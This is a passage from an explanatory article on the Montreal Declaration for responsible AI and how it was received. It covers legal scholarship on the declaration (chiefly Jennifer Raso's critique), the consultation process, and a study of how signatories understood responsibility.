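The federal government tried to regulate AI more directly through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), part of a bill introduced in June 2022. AIDA would have required those responsible for "high-impact" AI systems to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased results. This would have given some legal force to ideas in the declaration's principles of prudence and equity, which Quebec's personal information statutes barely address. The bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

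In late 2026 the closest binding counterparts to the declaration are still Quebec's two personal information statutes. They may change again. Both required the Commission to report to the government by 14 June 2026 on how they were working. Once the minister tables the report on the private-sector act, a National Assembly committee has a year to consider whether to amend it.

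## How did legal scholars receive the declaration?

Legal scholars have written very little about the declaration. For a 2024 article in the McGill Law Journal, Jennifer Raso looked for all published articles on it and found six, five from the humanities and social sciences and one from computer science. None was by a legal scholar. Raso says legal scholars had instead examined government initiatives such as AIDA and the federal directive on automated decisions.

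A count like this could miss legal work in French, but Raso did read French sources, including Armand Ngaketcha's 2021 article on the declaration in *Droit, Santé et Société*. The journal's name includes the French word for "law", so Raso presumably classified articles by their authors' discipline rather than by journal.

Daniel Mockle, a law professor at the Université du Québec à Montréal, devotes about 90 pages to the law on digital public services in Quebec and Canada in *La question du droit dans la transformation numérique des administrations publiques* (2019). He mentions the declaration in one footnote, where he says it is of real interest. The footnote is in a passage about a book that lists about twenty charters, codes and similar texts on AI and robots.

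Mockle's wider argument is still relevant to texts like the declaration. Some people prefer soft law because the technology changes quickly and many parties have to agree, while others want legislation to protect the public. He accepts that legislation suits some subjects poorly, but concludes that guidelines, policies, administrative charters and strategies can't settle questions of rights. He was mainly criticising governments that used such documents to run their own digital services. The criticism applies less well to the declaration, whose organisers never offered it as a replacement for legislation.

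Catherine Régis planned a fuller discussion in her lecture *Que pouvons-nous attendre de la Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable*. According to its announcement, the lecture would cover the declaration's content, the process behind it, and the issues it raised for AI and for the law. But Régis belonged to the scientific team, so this was an insider's account, and it was a lecture rather than a published article. Neither example contradicts Raso's count, so Raso's own article is probably the fullest legal analysis of the declaration.

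### Public law without the safeguards

Raso treats the declaration as an example of the "responsible AI" movement, a loose collection of companies, consultancies and research institutes that publish principles for AI. Raso read documents, interviewed people in the movement and attended its events in Montreal and Toronto. The article is mostly about digital government, where software helps officials decide who may cross a border or receive benefits.

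Raso regards such principles as a form of self-regulation, even if their authors call them ethics. The declaration also looks a lot like public law, which governs what the state may do. Its organisers held consultations, as governments do before making rules, and its broad principles need interpretation, as a constitution does.

The closest match is the clause on justifying decisions that affect someone's life, quality of life or reputation. Raso compares it to "deference as respect", an approach in which Canadian courts defer to officials but pay attention to the reasons for their decisions.

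The comparison is fair, though the courts may be less demanding than it suggests. Mockle thinks the Supreme Court has retreated since 2011, because people can no longer overturn a decision merely by showing that the reasons were incomplete. But he points out that Quebec's Act respecting administrative justice already requires government bodies to give reasons when they refuse a request. Unlike the declaration, this duty is enforceable.

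One of Raso's main complaints is that the declaration lacks enforcement. Engineers and lawyers also have broad ethical principles, but a professional body licenses them, hears complaints and can punish them. Nobody can lose a licence for ignoring the declaration. Companies can also get rid of employees who take such principles seriously. Raso gives the example of Timnit Gebru, the co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, and says Google fired her in 2020 after she refused to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models.

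This criticism is right, because the organisers only recommended audits and certification, which gave nobody the power to inspect a company. The penalties for breaching some similar duties come from Law 25. Gautrais complained that technical standards were too soft, so he would probably have agreed with Raso on this point.

### People, machines and institutions

In the declaration's preamble, the drafters say people can now build autonomous systems for complex tasks that once seemed to require "natural intelligence alone". Raso thinks this contrast between autonomous systems and natural intelligence is artificial. Processing large amounts of information has always taken many people, with devices to record and calculate and institutions to organise the work. AI systems also need people to design them and to collect, label and correct their data.

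Suppose a welfare office refuses someone benefits because an old database contains the wrong income, the software flags the file, and a clerk with five minutes per case accepts the flag. The ministry chose the software and set the clerk's workload. If the office tells the applicant only which factors the software used, the applicant learns a small part of what went wrong.

Raso admits that the principle of democratic participation partly reflects this. It would open the code of public authorities' decision-making algorithms to everyone, unless misuse could cause serious danger. It would also let people affected by a system deliberate on its objectives and limits.

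The organisers went further in their report than in the declaration. Dilhac and Abrassart (2018), in *Démarche et méthodologie*, the part of the final report on method, write that even human intelligence is largely algorithmic. They ask whether to blame the developer, the company that profits or the body that certified the product if Melody, a chatbot that diagnoses illnesses, is wrong and a patient gets much sicker. They also ask whether society should spend the money on human doctors instead. These are questions about institutions, so Raso's criticism fits the declaration's wording better than the organisers' thinking.

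### Present and future harms

Raso also objects that the declaration treats the harms of AI as a future problem. Even its title refers to AI's "development", as if the systems were not yet in use. By 2018, researchers had already documented harm from facial recognition and from software that governments used to manage welfare. New systems often learn from the data of old ones, so they can repeat the same biases.

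Raso says the consultations seem to have neglected tools already in use for border security, facial recognition and risk assessment. The workshop stories mostly support this criticism. The organisers set them in 2025 because they expected AI to spread quickly in the 2020s. At least two did involve risk assessment: the one about the judge and the reoffending algorithm, and one in which police arrest a man as a precaution because his combined personal data mark him as a possible threat. None was about borders or immigration. Because the stories were fiction, participants had no real cases or victims to examine.

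Raso goes too far on discrimination. One clause says AI should help eliminate domination based on differences of power, wealth or knowledge, and Raso infers that hierarchies of race, gender and immigration status "appear perfectly acceptable". But the preceding clause says AI systems must not create or reinforce discrimination based on social, sexual, ethnic, cultural or religious differences, among others.

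Raso also connects the declaration's references to "sentient beings" and "superior well-being" with longtermism, effective altruism and transhumanism, movements whose leading figures Raso accuses of supporting policies similar to eugenics. The evidence for this connection is weak. Moral philosophers commonly speak of "sentient beings" to include animals, which more likely explains the phrase. Raso has a better point about the clause that lets an AI system cause ill-being if the result is greater well-being than people could otherwise attain. The drafters don't say whose well-being counts or who decides.

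### Who took part

Raso calls the consultations opaque. According to the article, the public record doesn't show who took part, what they discussed, what information reached the people leading the process, or how far anyone could dissent. (Raso also says the consultations lasted two years, but they took about one.)

Some of this information was available. Dilhac and Abrassart name more than 200 participants and give a breakdown by gender, age, education and occupation. The breakdown includes 122 men and 105 women, fewer than half of the 500 or more people who attended. Most participants had post-secondary education and were between 19 and 34.

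The breakdown leaves out ethnicity and disability. The omission is awkward because the organisers had said that each group should be as diverse as possible in social background, gender, generation and ethnic origin. They held one session at the Maison d'Haïti, a Haitian community centre in Montreal, where secondary school students and retirees discussed the smart refrigerator story. The participants talked about cooking as a way of showing affection, which nobody had raised in other discussions of the story. That session is only weak evidence of who attended the others.

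Besides the table on driverless cars, the organisers described one other discussion in detail. About ten researchers and other specialists and one member of the public considered a delivery company that might cut a third of its jobs because of AI. They raised political concerns about the power of the big technology companies and about a "discourse of urgency" that left no time for democratic debate. Their imaginary front page announced a $2 billion fund, paid for by productivity gains from AI, to help people retrain.

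Participants could therefore dissent. Dilhac and Abrassart report that some objected to the idea that technology can organise society rationally, and that others doubted public institutions were willing or able to regulate such profitable products. Some also asked whether writing principles for AI amounted to endorsing it. The organisers said these objections had a basis in history and deserved an answer. But they asked critics not to undermine efforts to guide AI, and said that criticism would not stop innovation or change its course.

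The organisers' approach to moderation also gives Raso's complaint some support. They warned that a group suspicious of AI at the start would probably be completely hostile by the end, and wanted diverse groups and moderation, including surprise events in the stories, to prevent this. The concern was reasonable, since groups do tend to become more extreme as they talk, but the organisers give no example of a group becoming too enthusiastic about AI.

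Raso also criticises the choice of experts. The team had no specialists in race studies, disability studies, media studies, or science and technology studies (the study of how science and technology develop within society). Raso thinks the disciplines it did include tend to take problems out of context. Moral philosophers work with abstractions, and lawyers draw technical boundaries that can make social and political causes seem irrelevant.

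Raso's description of the team as computer scientists, philosophers and legal scholars omits Lehoux, who came from public health. The consulted experts included a criminologist, a patient representative and a diversity coordinator. The organisers modelled their workshops on the "hybrid forum", in which experts and the public work on a problem together. They took the idea from a book co-written by Michel Callon, a leading figure in science and technology studies whom Raso also cites. None of this is a substitute for giving a specialist in race or disability a say over the text, so that part of the criticism is still valid.

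The remark about lawyers doesn't fit Gautrais very well, because his work on Uber's contracts and pricing software is close to the kind of analysis Raso wants. It is unclear whether he brought this approach to the team, and the declaration's clauses show little sign of it.

### Raso's alternative

Raso proposes two changes. The first is to treat an AI system as infrastructure, with many people, tools and institutions that each affect the result. Drafters could then give specific duties to the people at each stage. In the welfare example, whoever maintains the database would have to document where the data came from, the office would train its clerks, and auditors would check the whole process for bottlenecks and for places where applicants can challenge a decision. Raso prefers "infrastructure" to "network" because describing a network can hide that some members have much more power than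 others.

The other change is to make the drafting process "agonistic", meaning open to disagreement. Organisers would invite scholars hostile to the project, study the harm that earlier systems caused, and let these groups challenge the text. Raso found AI developers consistently unwilling to engage with knowledge that disrupted their vision of the future, and so expects resistance.

These proposals would probably produce a more specific declaration, but they wouldn't do much about enforcement, because a company could ignore a detailed duty as easily as a vague one. Raso says deeper legal changes are also necessary but doesn't describe them.

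### Criticism from outside law

Some of Raso's argument comes from the social scientists Jonathan Roberge, Marius Senneville and Kevin Morin, who argued in *Big Data & Society* in 2020 that the declaration defines the problems in advance and so limits who can help to solve them. They think its drafters mention dangers mainly to show awareness, which neutralises criticism. They also complain that the drafters don't ask whether AI technologies are safe, whether anyone should develop them, or whether some kinds of surveillance should be illegal.

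The organisers' request that critics not undermine the project fits this account quite well. But Roberge and his co-authors are less convincing on the last point, because in the case of Melody the organisers did ask whether such products were worth developing.

The philosopher Thierry Ménissier also published an article on the declaration in the political theory journal *Raisons politiques* in 2020. In the title, he asks whether AI is having a "Machiavellian moment", a historian's phrase for the point when a republic confronts its fragility. Raso cites the article on how the declaration's principles relate to their sub-principles.

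### How signatories understood responsibility

Ménissier later helped supervise a small study of what organisations did after signing the declaration. For *Rapport sur la mise en pratique de la notion de responsabilité*, Bretel (2023), a doctoral student in AI ethics, contacted nearly 150 signatories and interviewed about ten. They included investment funds, software companies, artists, human rights bodies and support centres for people in difficulty. Bretel did the work in Montreal between September and December 2023. Dilhac also supervised the study, so it was not independent of the project.

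The interviewees had very different ideas of responsibility. One company's engineers left it to an ethicist who followed each project from design to market. A respondent from the social economy associated it with an elected board and one vote per person. A software company thought it had a small share of responsibility for products that used its code, such as cars and medical robots. Another respondent wanted outsiders to be able to audit AI models.

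Bretel concludes that organisations were still working out the ethical and legal issues. Many treated "responsibility" as a synonym for ethics, and many had signed the declaration as a general code of ethics despite having little to do with computing. Some signed after experiences such as harassment, plagiarism or identity theft. Bretel also found that responsibility received more attention than any other principle, but this means little because the interviews were about responsibility.

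The study included too few interviews to show how signatories in general behave. The organisations that replied were probably more interested in the declaration than those that didn't. Bretel also relied mostly on what the organisations said about themselves, which doesn't establish that signing changed how anyone built or used AI. But the range of answers supports Raso's complaint about enforcement, because the signatories were largely free to decide what responsibility required.

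One respondent described a jurist close to the organisation who was angry with ethicists because he thought regulating AI was a job for jurists. The respondent defended the ethicists, saying that law is strong but slow and that ethics can respond sooner. The respondent added that ethicists were regulating new technologies for longer and longer because organisations found this cheaper and more flexible.
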